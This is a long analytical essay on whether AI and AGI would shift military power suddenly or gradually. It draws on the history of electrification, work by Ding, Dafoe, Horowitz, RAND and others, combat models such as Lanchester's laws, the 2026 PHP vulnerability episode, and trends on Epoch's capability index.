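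The electrification of factories shows why that last condition takes so long to meet. Before electrification, a single steam engine typically drove all the machines in a factory through shafts and belts. Owners who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Electric motors supplied just under 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. The full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about 50 years after the first industrial electric generators.

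Ding and Dafoe treat an armed force like an economy, with branches and units in place of industries. A general-purpose technology strengthens it directly, through many separate improvements, and indirectly, by raising factory output so that the country can make more weapons of every kind. Both effects come late, because each branch has to train people and reorganise. Ding and Dafoe call this process a "general-purpose military transformation".

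Electricity fits this account well. Navies and armies used it for searchlights, telegraphs, radios, gun controls and submarine motors. It was also essential to the dreadnought, the battleship usually credited as the period's great naval innovation, because it let a central director aim and fire all the ship's heavy guns together. Its indirect effect, through manufacturing, was at least as large. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap, plentiful electricity with making this growth possible.

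The dates they give for radio and electric gun firing show how much the delay varied:

| | Radio at sea | Radio in aircraft | Electric firing of naval guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First military use | British fleet, 1900 | 1916–1918 | British navy, early 1870s |
| First use in war | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–1905 | First World War, with very poor results | First World War |
| Widespread adoption | British navy, 1914 | German air force, 1938 | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 |

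Naval radio took 14 years to go from first use to widespread adoption, while electric gun firing took more than 40. The delay for naval radio grows to 26 years if the count starts with Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888. Some of the longest delays are less convincing. For example, Ding and Dafoe count the electrically powered machine guns that American forces used in Vietnam as the army's late version of electric firing, but these were a new kind of weapon rather than an old idea the army had been slow to adopt.

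The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, in large part because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Radio let headquarters send orders to captains at sea, who had previously made their own decisions there.

People at the time also expected the wrong things from electricity. Magazines in the 1880s and 1890s predicted electric rays that would revolutionise war, and Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did as much as anyone to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s Britain's Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into rumours of a German death ray. He doubted that one was possible and suggested using radio to detect aircraft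 instead. Radar was later pivotal in the Second World War.

This history is a reason to be wary of predictions that AGI will produce a single decisive weapon. Ding and Dafoe expect AI's main military effects to come from communications, intelligence, logistics, cyber operations and better factories, more than from autonomous weapons. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. But they say that nobody can yet foresee AI's military uses with any confidence, and the same doubt applies to this date. They note some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies raise productivity sooner than older ones did, and accept that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as its capacity for autonomy.

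### Slow change can still favour the strong

Even a gradual change could leave some states behind. Ding and Dafoe argue that states with a strong civilian industry in a general-purpose technology are best placed to exploit it, and that this advantage matters more when the technology spreads slowly. An army can buy a few dynamos from abroad, for example, but to electrify thoroughly it needs electricians, engineers, spare parts and factories, most of which come from the civilian economy.

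Their main evidence compares Britain with Russia. Britain entered the First World War with a strong electrical industry and became very good at intercepting and disrupting German radio. Russia was also a major power, but its electrical industry was weak, and its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. One of the two main Russian armies in the Tannenberg campaign of August 1914 had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians lacked equipment and people who knew how to encrypt messages, so the Germans learned their detailed marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 men. Poor communications made the defeat much worse, though the Russian commanders also coordinated badly.

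The Russian army had tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. It had been ahead in one area, electrically fired mines, which damaged two British ships in the Crimean War in the 1850s. In 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian school that taught their use. But Russia had few other groups with such skills. It also depended on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and Russian industry could not replace them when the First World War cut off imports.

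Russia was poorer than Britain, so its failure might have had little to do with electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which a navy could master with a much smaller group of specialists. Russia nearly kept up here. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched their foreign counterparts. This makes general backwardness a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because even the submarines relied on German engines. Ding and Dafoe also warn against generalising from the single case of electricity.

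Tannenberg also shows that a technology can spread gradually and still have sudden military consequences. Electricity was still decades from its full military effect in 1914, yet Russia's lag in adopting it helped Germany destroy a Russian army within a week. If AI follows the same pattern, a state could fall a little further behind every year without noticing until it fought a war.

### Money and organisation

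In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory" holds that a state adopting a military innovation needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. These two requirements determine how fast an innovation spreads and who gains from it. Rich states benefit most from an innovation that is expensive but fits easily into existing units. If it is cheap but requires an armed force to abolish its most prestigious branch, a rich state may do worse than a poorer one with less to lose.

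The second requirement could be a serious problem for the leading powers as they adopt AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz observes that it is hard to argue for disruptive change inside an armed force that already believes it is the best. If swarms of cheap drones made large warships or crewed aircraft obsolete, the navies and air forces with the most of these ships and planes would have the most to give up.

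Organisational change can be slow even when no new technology is involved. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, notes that the US Army started designing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. Steckler, who builds on both Horowitz and Ding, expects changing how the Army fights to be even harder.

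Horowitz and Ding draw different conclusions about who would benefit. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects the advantage of moving first to be limited in most applications because AI is a general-purpose technology. Private companies lead its development, and if the algorithms that armed forces need resemble commercial ones, many countries will be able to get them. In his 2018 article he suggested that this could narrow the gap between the United States, China and others. He added that it might not if the most valuable military AI came only from military laboratories, or if computing cost so much that only the richest states could afford the best systems.

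Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is only a small part of using it. Most of their disagreement with Horowitz disappears if the two sides are describing different stages, since models could spread quickly, as Horowitz expects, while the ability to build an armed force around them stayed concentrated in a few countries. On both accounts, the first owner of AGI gains less than the threshold view implies. Horowitz expects others to get similar tools soon, while Ding and Dafoe expect the advantage to go to the country with the broadest base of AI engineers, whoever built AGI first.

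### A test for military revolutions

A change that depends on organisation can still be revolutionary. Defence analysts use the term "revolution in military affairs" for a new combination of operations and organisation, often driven by technology, that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. Soviet theorists developed the idea when they saw the United States linking advanced sensors to precision weapons and feared this would cancel out the Soviet advantage in numbers. Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, adapted it for American use. He insisted that technology only makes a revolution possible, and that the revolution comes when armed forces develop new concepts and often new organisations.

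CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, turned this idea into a test with four parts and applied it to AI:

1. **Technological change:** progress was fast but uneven, and systems often failed outside the conditions in which engineers had trained them.
2. **Military systems:** armed forces were adding AI to drones, maintenance, cyber operations and decision support, but without transforming any of them.
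3. **Operations:** American and Chinese plans for fighting still relied on familiar elements such as long-range fire and manoeuvre, with AI in a supporting role.
4. **Organisation:** neither country had restructured its forces because of AI.

CSET concluded that AI was unlikely to change military affairs fundamentally in the near term, but might change them gradually over the next decade or so.

CSET's analysis dates from an earlier stage of AI, when programmes such as drones that fly alongside crewed fighters were still new. The technical part of its conclusion is now less convincing, because it mentioned AI's history of "winters", periods when research almost stopped, and there has been none since. The organisational part has held up better, as Steckler found in August 2026 that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes without changing how the United States fights.

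CSET did not rule out a revolution. It thought AI could one day transform cyberwarfare or even nuclear deterrence, and warned that analysts who dismiss apparently irrelevant advances may give an advantage to a more creative enemy. It listed signs that would suggest a revolution was getting closer, including reliable methods for testing AI at scale and new doctrine that builds AI into training and the design of future forces. Most of these signs depend on the actions of officers and officials, so a new field manual might be better early evidence of a Chinese AI revolution than a new AI model.

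### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Supporters of the threshold view suggest that AI could organise its own adoption. If it could, the decades of delay in every earlier case would be weak evidence that AI would change military power gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Modernising it requires institutions to reform and to agree on matters such as who pays and who is blamed for a crash, however capable the software is. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier technology had already made those parts efficient.

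Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but we can infer little from that about how they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But they add that use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. This seems to me to count against their argument, because a software change removed an obstacle that had looked like human habit.

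Armed forces may also behave differently from businesses. Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) that they adopt AI faster because the usual restraints are weak. Competition rewards even a small advantage, taxpayers and civilians bear most of the consequences of mistakes, and secrecy limits outside criticism. A defence ministry can also order every unit to use AI, whereas firms each decide for themselves. Sullivan notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that military AI has "unique dynamics" and needs a deeper analysis.

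Sullivan's reasons explain fast buying and deployment better than fast improvement in fighting power. Secrecy, for example, removes an obstacle to adopting good systems, but it also protects bad ones, and an armed force that hides its failures from outsiders may take longer to learn from them.

Steckler expects that a total war against an equal opponent would remove most of the political, cultural and bureaucratic barriers to military AI, but that some technical and industrial problems would remain however urgent the need. He also warns that a force that waits for war before it changes may run out of time. Diffusion could therefore be slow for years and then speed up sharply during a war, which is still different from a sudden change on the day somebody builds AGI.

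Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view of AI as a normal technology would fail or stop being useful if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They said so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. The statement defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed on that condition. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that the world would not be normal at all if it were deployed within the decade.

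Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a sudden change, because they think no laboratory could build artificial general intelligence on its own. The system would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it improved. An armed force would have to train it through years of exercises and operations, during which people would see it improve and rivals would have time to respond. *AI 2027* argues that automated research could produce such a system much sooner. If this is right, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly armed forces could change.

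## The case for separate jumps in separate missions

In the war in Ukraine, the naval mission changed abruptly while the land mission did not. Ukraine had almost no navy left after Russia's invasion in 2022, but by the end of 2023 it had used sea drones and missiles to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base at Sevastopol, and had reopened a shipping route for Ukrainian grain. Both sides also used huge numbers of drones on land, but the front barely moved that year.

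People who hold the mission-by-mission view expect AI to produce more sudden jumps confined to particular missions. An armed force might suddenly become able to break into networks that it could not penetrate a year earlier, yet be no better at supplying a tank brigade. Few analysts argue for the view under that name. The case for it comes from research on how AI improves, the mathematics of combat, and what happened in cybersecurity in 2026.

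### Gentle, abrupt and spiky improvement

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, distinguishes three ways AI might improve as developers put more resources into it. It might improve gently, which the paper associates with the idea of AI as a normal technology. It might improve abruptly, so that a small lead in reaching superintelligence or some other level would be decisive. Or it might be "spiky", with extraordinary capabilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. The paper treats the difference as important mainly because it affects whether a state that is behind has reason to attack early.

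Pruet and colleagues also suggest where to expect spikes. They argue that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. They draw this lesson from the years up to 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman play at Go much earlier than many experts had thought possible. Hacking suits deep learning well, because an attempt to break into a test computer either works or fails, and the AI system can try again thousands of times. Planning a campaign suits it badly. But Pruet and colleagues expect researchers to find ways of measuring success on harder problems every year, so a spike could become likely in a mission where it looks unlikely today.

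A state might also be able to create a spike by putting more computing power into one problem. Since autumn 2024, AI companies have offered models that can use extra computing power to reason for longer before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks that are impossible with a little reasoning become possible with a lot. A government in a crisis could therefore take computers off all other work and use them to find submarines or break a code. How well this worked would depend on how fast the government could redirect them. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a political decision to use a country's computing for a national purpose and the capacity becoming available.

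### Planning one step deeper than the enemy

The paper's most original argument is about planning. Pruet and colleagues define a planner's horizon as the number of decisions ahead at which it can reliably judge consequences, given realistic limits on time, computing power and the quality of its information. They define a trap as a move that looks attractive at first and turns out badly only after a certain number of further decisions, and they call that number the trap's depth.

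Suppose an army can move its supplies through a port close to the front. This shortens every journey, so the army closes its old depots, sends the spare trucks elsewhere and plans its next attack around the faster deliveries. Seven decisions later, everything depends on one bridge, and the enemy destroys that bridge, having left the port undamaged for this reason. A staff that can see only five decisions ahead will take the port. An enemy that improves from seeing five decisions ahead to six plans slightly better but still cannot design this trap. The same improvement from six to seven makes the trap possible and gives the enemy a new way to win.

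For this reason, Pruet and colleagues expect operational options to increase in jumps as computing power grows, with the jumps coming when planning depth passes the depth of typical traps. They add that traps would become tempting to set. If the designer loses little when the enemy avoids a trap, setting traps can be worthwhile even if they often fail. For example, if a successful trap gains the designer ten units and a failed one loses two, setting it is worthwhile on average whenever the enemy has more than a one-in-six chance of falling for it.

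How sharp the overall change would be depends on how much real traps vary in depth, which nobody has measured. If most lie at about the same depth, a planner that can look that far ahead gains a whole class of operations at once. If they are spread evenly from three decisions to thirty, each extra step of planning reveals a few more, and overall performance rises smoothly. Chess programs behave more like the second case. Searching one move deeper can change a program's choice in a particular position, but over many games it has tended to make programs stronger by fairly steady amounts.

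War also limits planning depth because a military planner has to guess where the enemy's forces are, whereas a chess program has the position of every piece. A wrong guess about the third decision makes the planner's analysis of the seventh worthless, however much computing power it has. Pruet and colleagues' definition of planning depth allows for this, since it counts only reliable judgement. So better information about the enemy might increase planning depth more than a better AI model would, and an opponent could reduce it through deception.

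### Long operations and small errors

As with the ten missiles fired at an air base, smooth progress can produce a sharp change when a mission has many steps that must all succeed. Suppose an operation has 50 steps, an AI system has the same chance of completing each one, and a failure at one step does not affect the others. If the system completes 95% of steps, it completes the whole operation about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time. A general would consider the first system useless and the last one dependable, although their scores on a test of single steps differ by less than five percentage points.

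The date of the change depends on how long the operation is:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

As reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, the 10-step operation goes from risky to fairly dependable, while the 200-step operation is still likely to fail. The longer operation becomes practical only with the next improvement, which may come a year or five years later. So a single AI system that improves steadily can bring sudden changes in several missions at different times, as the mission-by-mission view predicts.

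Real operations are easier for the attacker in one respect, because people and machines can notice a mistake and try again. If a system that succeeds at each step 95% of the time can detect every failure and retry each failed step once, its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8% to 88%. Learning to recognise errors could therefore produce a larger jump in a system's success rate than years of improvement in its first attempts.

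In another respect they are harsher, because an enemy can make steps fail. If jamming and deception reduce a system's reliability from 99.9% to 99% per step, its success over 50 steps falls from 95% back to 61%. A defender who makes each step slightly harder can therefore undo a jump that took the attacker years to achieve. Failures are also rarely independent, since one wrong map or a change of enemy passwords could ruin ten steps at once.

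### RAND's four competitions

In a study published in January 2026, Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND looked for the missions that AI might change most. They divided warfare into four basic competitions and asked how AI would affect each. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, they considered what happens when human brainpower is no longer the bottleneck. This makes the study a useful test of the threshold view, because they accept much of what that view assumes about AI and then look for the limits that remain.

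The first competition is between quantity and quality. The RAND team expect AI to make uncrewed aircraft and other robotic systems cheaper and more capable, which could give large numbers of expendable machines a growing advantage over small numbers of excellent ones. They still expect the most sophisticated platforms to have important roles, according to the main findings reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

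AI will help armies find hidden forces by quickly combining data from many sensors. The RAND team nevertheless expect the contest between hiding and finding to stay open, because AI can also run deceptions on a scale that people could not manage. They imagine "fog of war machines" that direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move real troops when no satellite is overhead. An article in War on the Rocks that uses the same term describes how an army could also put the telltale marks of a fake into its genuine signals, so that an enemy AI trained to discard fakes would discard the genuine signals too.

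The RAND team support this finding with a result from computer science. Combining information from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This support is weaker than it first appears, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and computers routinely find good answers to many ordinary cases of NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes. A hider would have to keep creating hard cases deliberately. The team also argue, more simply and convincingly, that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

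The same argument applies to the third competition, between central and local command. The RAND team expects armed forces to keep the present mixture, called mission command, in which senior officers set the objectives and local commanders choose how to achieve them. It does not expect them to have AI direct every unit from headquarters, or to let each robot decide for itself. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. Better AI at both levels would not remove this difference, particularly when the enemy is jamming the link between them.

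The fourth competition is between cyber offence and cyber defence. Attackers currently have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code. The RAND team expect AI to help defenders more in the long term, mainly by writing software with fewer flaws. They accept that attackers will always be able to get into some networks, and that the AI systems guarding a network are also new targets.

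The RAND team expect a large shift towards quantity, a continuing contest between hiding and finding, no new model of command, and a long-term shift towards the defence in cyber. These findings support the claim that AI will affect different missions differently, but they give less support to the claim that the changes will be sudden, since most describe the direction of change and not its speed. Overall, the team advise the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", as quoted in MIT Security Studies Program's *Burdette* (2026). They also warn against relying on an unassailable first-mover advantage in AI and recommend planning for opponents who adapt.

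### How 950 drones could beat 300 better aircraft

The competition between quantity and quality has a sharp threshold, and the RAND team's example shows where it lies. In ScienceBlog's account, 950 cheaper drones defeat 300 autonomous fighters that are each nine times as good as a single drone.

The result comes from a model of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War. Under his square law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets. The 300 fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the 950 drones have a strength of 1 × 950², or 902,500.

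The law also predicts how many machines survive. If D drones and A fighters are still flying, the fighters destroy drones at a rate proportional to 9A, and the drones destroy fighters at a rate proportional to D. So D² − 9A² stays the same throughout the battle. Here it starts at 92,500, so when the last fighter is gone, √92,500 drones are left, or about 304.

| Drones at the start | Survivors when the battle ends |
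|---|---|
| 850 | 99 fighters |
| 900 | None on either side |
| 950 | 304 drones |
| 1,000 | 436 drones |

If a factory raised its output from 850 drones to 950, an increase of 12%, the side it supplied would go from losing its whole force to destroying the enemy's, even if the drones themselves stayed the same. An air force that counted its rival's drones every year might see steady growth and not realise that it would now lose.

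The 9-to-1 figure comes from the RAND team's estimate of the rough advantage that the Me 262, the German jet fighter of the Second World War, had over the American P-51 Mustang. The team estimate that this is about as much as either side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. By the square law, the Mustangs could offset this advantage by outnumbering the jets three to one. American pilots also reduced the advantage by attacking the jets during takeoff or landing, when they were slow.

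Cost creates a second threshold. To make up for a ninefold disadvantage in quality, a country needs three times as many machines, so the cheaper ones become the better choice once they cost less than a third as much. ScienceBlog reports the RAND team's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost as much as about 202 J-20s, so the drone force would cost less than 300 J-20s. But the 300 fighters in the example are also autonomous, and they might be cheaper than a J-20 because they carry no pilot. If each cost only 2.5 times as much as a drone, the drone force would cost more.

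The square law ignores luck, fuel, distance, weather, surprise and retreat. Above all, it assumes that every machine on both sides can fight at once. If the 950 drones arrive in two waves of 475, each wave has a strength of only 225,625. By the same law, the fighters would instead destroy both waves and have about 200 aircraft left.

If the fighting breaks up into separate duels, Lanchester's linear law applies, and a side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The fighters then have a strength of 2,700 against 950, and the drones would need to number more than 2,700 to win. The drones therefore have to reach the battle together, coordinate their attacks and keep doing so under jamming. AI might provide this coordination, in which case better software would move a battle from the linear law to the square law. That would be another jump, probably larger than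 one from any increase in production.

Modern forces also fire missiles in groups, which neither law describes well. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) pairs Lanchester's laws with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. These subtract the missiles the defence can stop from those that arrive, and the remainder do the damage. Suppose ten ships can together stop 30 missiles, and two hits sink a ship. An attack with 30 missiles sinks none, one with 40 sinks five, and one with 50 sinks all ten. There is a threshold here too, but the defender can raise it by buying more interceptors.

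People who hold the threshold view could object to the limit of nine by pointing to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition destroyed about 100 Iraqi tanks for each one it lost. The RAND team's limit applies to sophisticated opponents, and Iraq was not one. But Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could quickly leave any opponent as outmatched as Iraq was. If one side's aircraft were 100 times as good, the other would need ten times as many to match them, and few countries could build that many before the war ended. The limit is based on what human designers have achieved against one another, so it cannot rule out such a gap.

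### What happened in cybersecurity in 2026

Cyber operations are the best test of the mission-by-mission view, because Pruet and colleagues chose them as their example of a spike and AI improved greatly at them in 2026. That October, two flaws in the programming language PHP showed that finding a weakness can fall far short of being able to use it.

A security weakness matters only if someone relies on the flawed system. If an AI system broke a new method for signing digital messages while experts were still reviewing it, the designers could withdraw the method, and no army or bank would have to replace anything. That would be a striking jump in capability with almost no effect on security. If the same discovery came ten years later, in secret, when the method protected military orders, it could be a disaster.

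PHP, by contrast, was already widely used, and about 70% of websites whose programming language is known run on it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two critical flaws in it in August. The flaws affected every version of PHP from the previous decade and could let a stranger take over a server. The researchers planned to announce the flaws and a fix on 21 October, but somebody leaked some of the details a day early. French government bodies, the Dutch cybersecurity centre and many others took their websites offline until they could install the fix.

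Attackers reacted within hours. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and eventually millions. Amazon found that someone had tried to use the flaws on 17 October, before they were public. Yet SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no publicly known victim and no widespread exploitation by the afternoon of 26 October. Attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy to break into. Real servers varied in their settings, and many had protections that made an attack unreliable.

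This was partly luck, because the defenders were slow. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that 32.5 million PHP services still seemed to be running vulnerable versions almost a week after the flaws became public. Only about a quarter of the services that revealed their version had a fixed one. Installations of the fix surged for two days and then fell sharply. Some of the 32.5 million may have been safe, since some suppliers repair software without changing its version number, but the fix clearly spread much more slowly than news of the flaws.

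Successful attacks soon followed. Before the end of October, the security company Dream reported that Chinese hackers had combined the PHP flaws with another weakness to take over 25 servers, some allegedly belonging to organisations linked to the US government. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) dates the start of the campaign to 23 October, so it was already under way when observers were noting the lack of victims. There may have been other attacks, because confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later, as Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of another security company, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

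For military power, the 25 servers matter more than the lack of mass exploitation. An intelligence service needs an attack that works on its target's firewall and can spend weeks adapting it, whereas a criminal sending spam needs one that works everywhere. The lack of mass exploitation is therefore only weak evidence that AI has not changed espionage.

The PHP case is stronger evidence against the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described. Such a strike has to disable enough of an enemy's networks at once to prevent any reply, so it must work reliably across many different systems. Attackers using the PHP flaws did not achieve that in the first days. But those flaws were public, which gave defenders a warning they would not get in a war. A state that had kept a hundred such flaws secret would be a much more serious threat.

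The PHP case also complicates the RAND team's long-term forecast for cyber. AI helped the defenders find the flaws, as the team would expect, but attackers can also learn where to look from every flaw that AI finds in old software, and millions of owners then have to patch their systems. AI might therefore help attackers for several years, while the world still runs on code that people wrote, and help defenders once better code has replaced it. A state that timed its attack for those early years would gain from a jump that later disappeared.

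### Whether separate jumps would add up to one threshold

If AI brought sudden changes to ten missions in the same year, and one country had all ten, the distinction between this view and the threshold view would hardly matter to its enemies. One reason to expect something like this is that frontier models tend to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together. If this continues, Pruet and colleagues expect the group that first reaches one threshold to be the first to reach many.

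Abilities that improve together can still become good enough for military use at different times. A student may get better at every subject each year and still pass the examinations in different years, because some are harder. In the table of long and short operations, a single rising level of reliability makes three operations practical at three different times. A country that reached every threshold first would gain a series of advantages, and whether it held them all at once would depend on how long each one lasted.

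Suppose a country gains one new military advantage a year and its rivals need two years to copy or counter each one. It then holds about two at any time. If AI makes research ten times faster for everybody, the leader gains ten advantages a year, but its rivals counter each of them in about ten weeks, so it still holds two. If only the leader speeds up, it holds 20. Faster progress therefore does not turn separate jumps into a threshold unless the leader speeds up and its rivals' ability to respond does not. In war, their responses include cheap ones such as digging tunnels, changing codes and building decoys.

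The jumps may also work against each other. Pruet and colleagues' examples of scientific advances that could upset the military balance include coatings that hide aircraft and ships from sensors, which help the side that is hiding, and new sensors that find submarines, which help the side that is searching. Other advances would reinforce each other. Breaking an enemy's codes reveals where its forces are, which makes a large stock of cheap drones far more dangerous.

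Many jumps might not favour the country with the best AI. If numbers come to matter more than quality, the advantage goes to whoever can build the most drones, and a country with good AI and enormous factories might do better than one with superb AI and small factories. The first owner of AGI could even be worse off after such a change if it had spent decades buying a few excellent aircraft.

Some goals require success in all of several missions. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find its submarines, find its mobile launchers and stop any missiles that survived. Sudden breakthroughs in only two of these missions would leave it exposed to retaliation. Other goals require success in only one mission. A state that wanted to seize an island might only need to make it unsafe, for a few weeks, for its neighbour's ships to leave port.

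Separate jumps could still look like a single threshold to the losing side. Armed forces hide their best capabilities in peacetime, so a country might make sudden gains in codebreaking, drones and deception, one after another over ten years, and use them all for the first time when a war begins. Its enemy would face a sudden and perhaps decisive change in military power, but the timing would depend on when the war started rather than when AGI arrived.

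## Whether AI capability itself advances in jumps

If several military advantages did arrive at once, the most likely cause would be a jump in the AI behind them. To tell whether AI jumps, we need to measure how sudden a change is. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, does this by comparing each new record with the level that the old trend predicted for that date, then dividing the difference by the old yearly rate of progress. If the record length for bridges had been rising by 10 metres a year and a new bridge was 500 metres longer than predicted, that would be a 50-year jump.

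AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, a superconductor discovered in 1987, and the first nuclear weapons, which made one of the largest jumps. The best chemical explosives of 1945 were less than twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The Nagasaki bomb weighed under five tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, some 4,500 times its own weight. At the earlier rate of progress, that step would have taken about 7,000 years. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence on cost was weak.

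AI Impacts found ten such events in 37 trends, many of which covered a century or more, so large jumps are rare but do happen. The true rate is probably lower, because it chose many of the trends after someone had suggested that they contained a jump.

### The record on Epoch's index

The closest thing to a single trend for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI calculates it from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. A simple average would mislead, because most AI models have taken only some of the tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s. The expected score on a benchmark is then

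1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

On this scale, a jump would be a score far above the line through earlier record scores. A lasting increase in the line's slope would be an acceleration, and Epoch has found one. The best models improved by about 6 points a year until OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models in September 2024, and have improved by about 14 points a year since then.

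Nobody could have been sure of this at the time, because the first record-holder of the new kind, o1-mini, scored 4 points above the old trend, which was within the normal scatter. Three months later, o1 scored more than 8 points above the trend, equal to about 16 months of progress at the old rate.

Epoch fitted the newer trend to models released up to June 2026. Its 11 November newsletter reported a score of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

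| Model | Release | Score | Trend for that date | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 | On trend |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 155 | On trend |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 | Two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 166 | Two to three months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 | Five months |

Fable 5.2's score is at the top of the range where Epoch expected 90% of new records to fall. AI Impacts measures a jump by how long the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. By that measure, Fable 5.2's 6-point gain is a five-month jump, far below the 100 years that AI Impacts counts as large. But at the pace before September 2024, the same gain would have taken a year.

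Progress may have sped up again. The record rose by 11 or 12 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, about twice the usual rate. Two new records are too few to establish a trend, especially as each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. But Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later, so the rise is less likely to be a fluke in one model.

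How sudden progress looks also depends on how often companies release models. Many people were disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025, but *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People had already seen most of the improvement in the many models OpenAI released in between. For this reason, the paper advises judging progress by long trends.

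Aschenbrenner expected so few large training runs during an intelligence explosion that each new model would be a big step. That has not happened so far. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set new records on Epoch's index, one every seven or eight weeks. But if a company kept its best models to itself for a year, outsiders would see a jump even though its staff had seen steady improvement.

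### Jumps inside the average

An index can rise smoothly even when one skill improves suddenly. If an index were a simple average of 20 tests, and a new model went from 10% to 90% on one of them while its other scores stayed the same, the average would rise by only 4 points.

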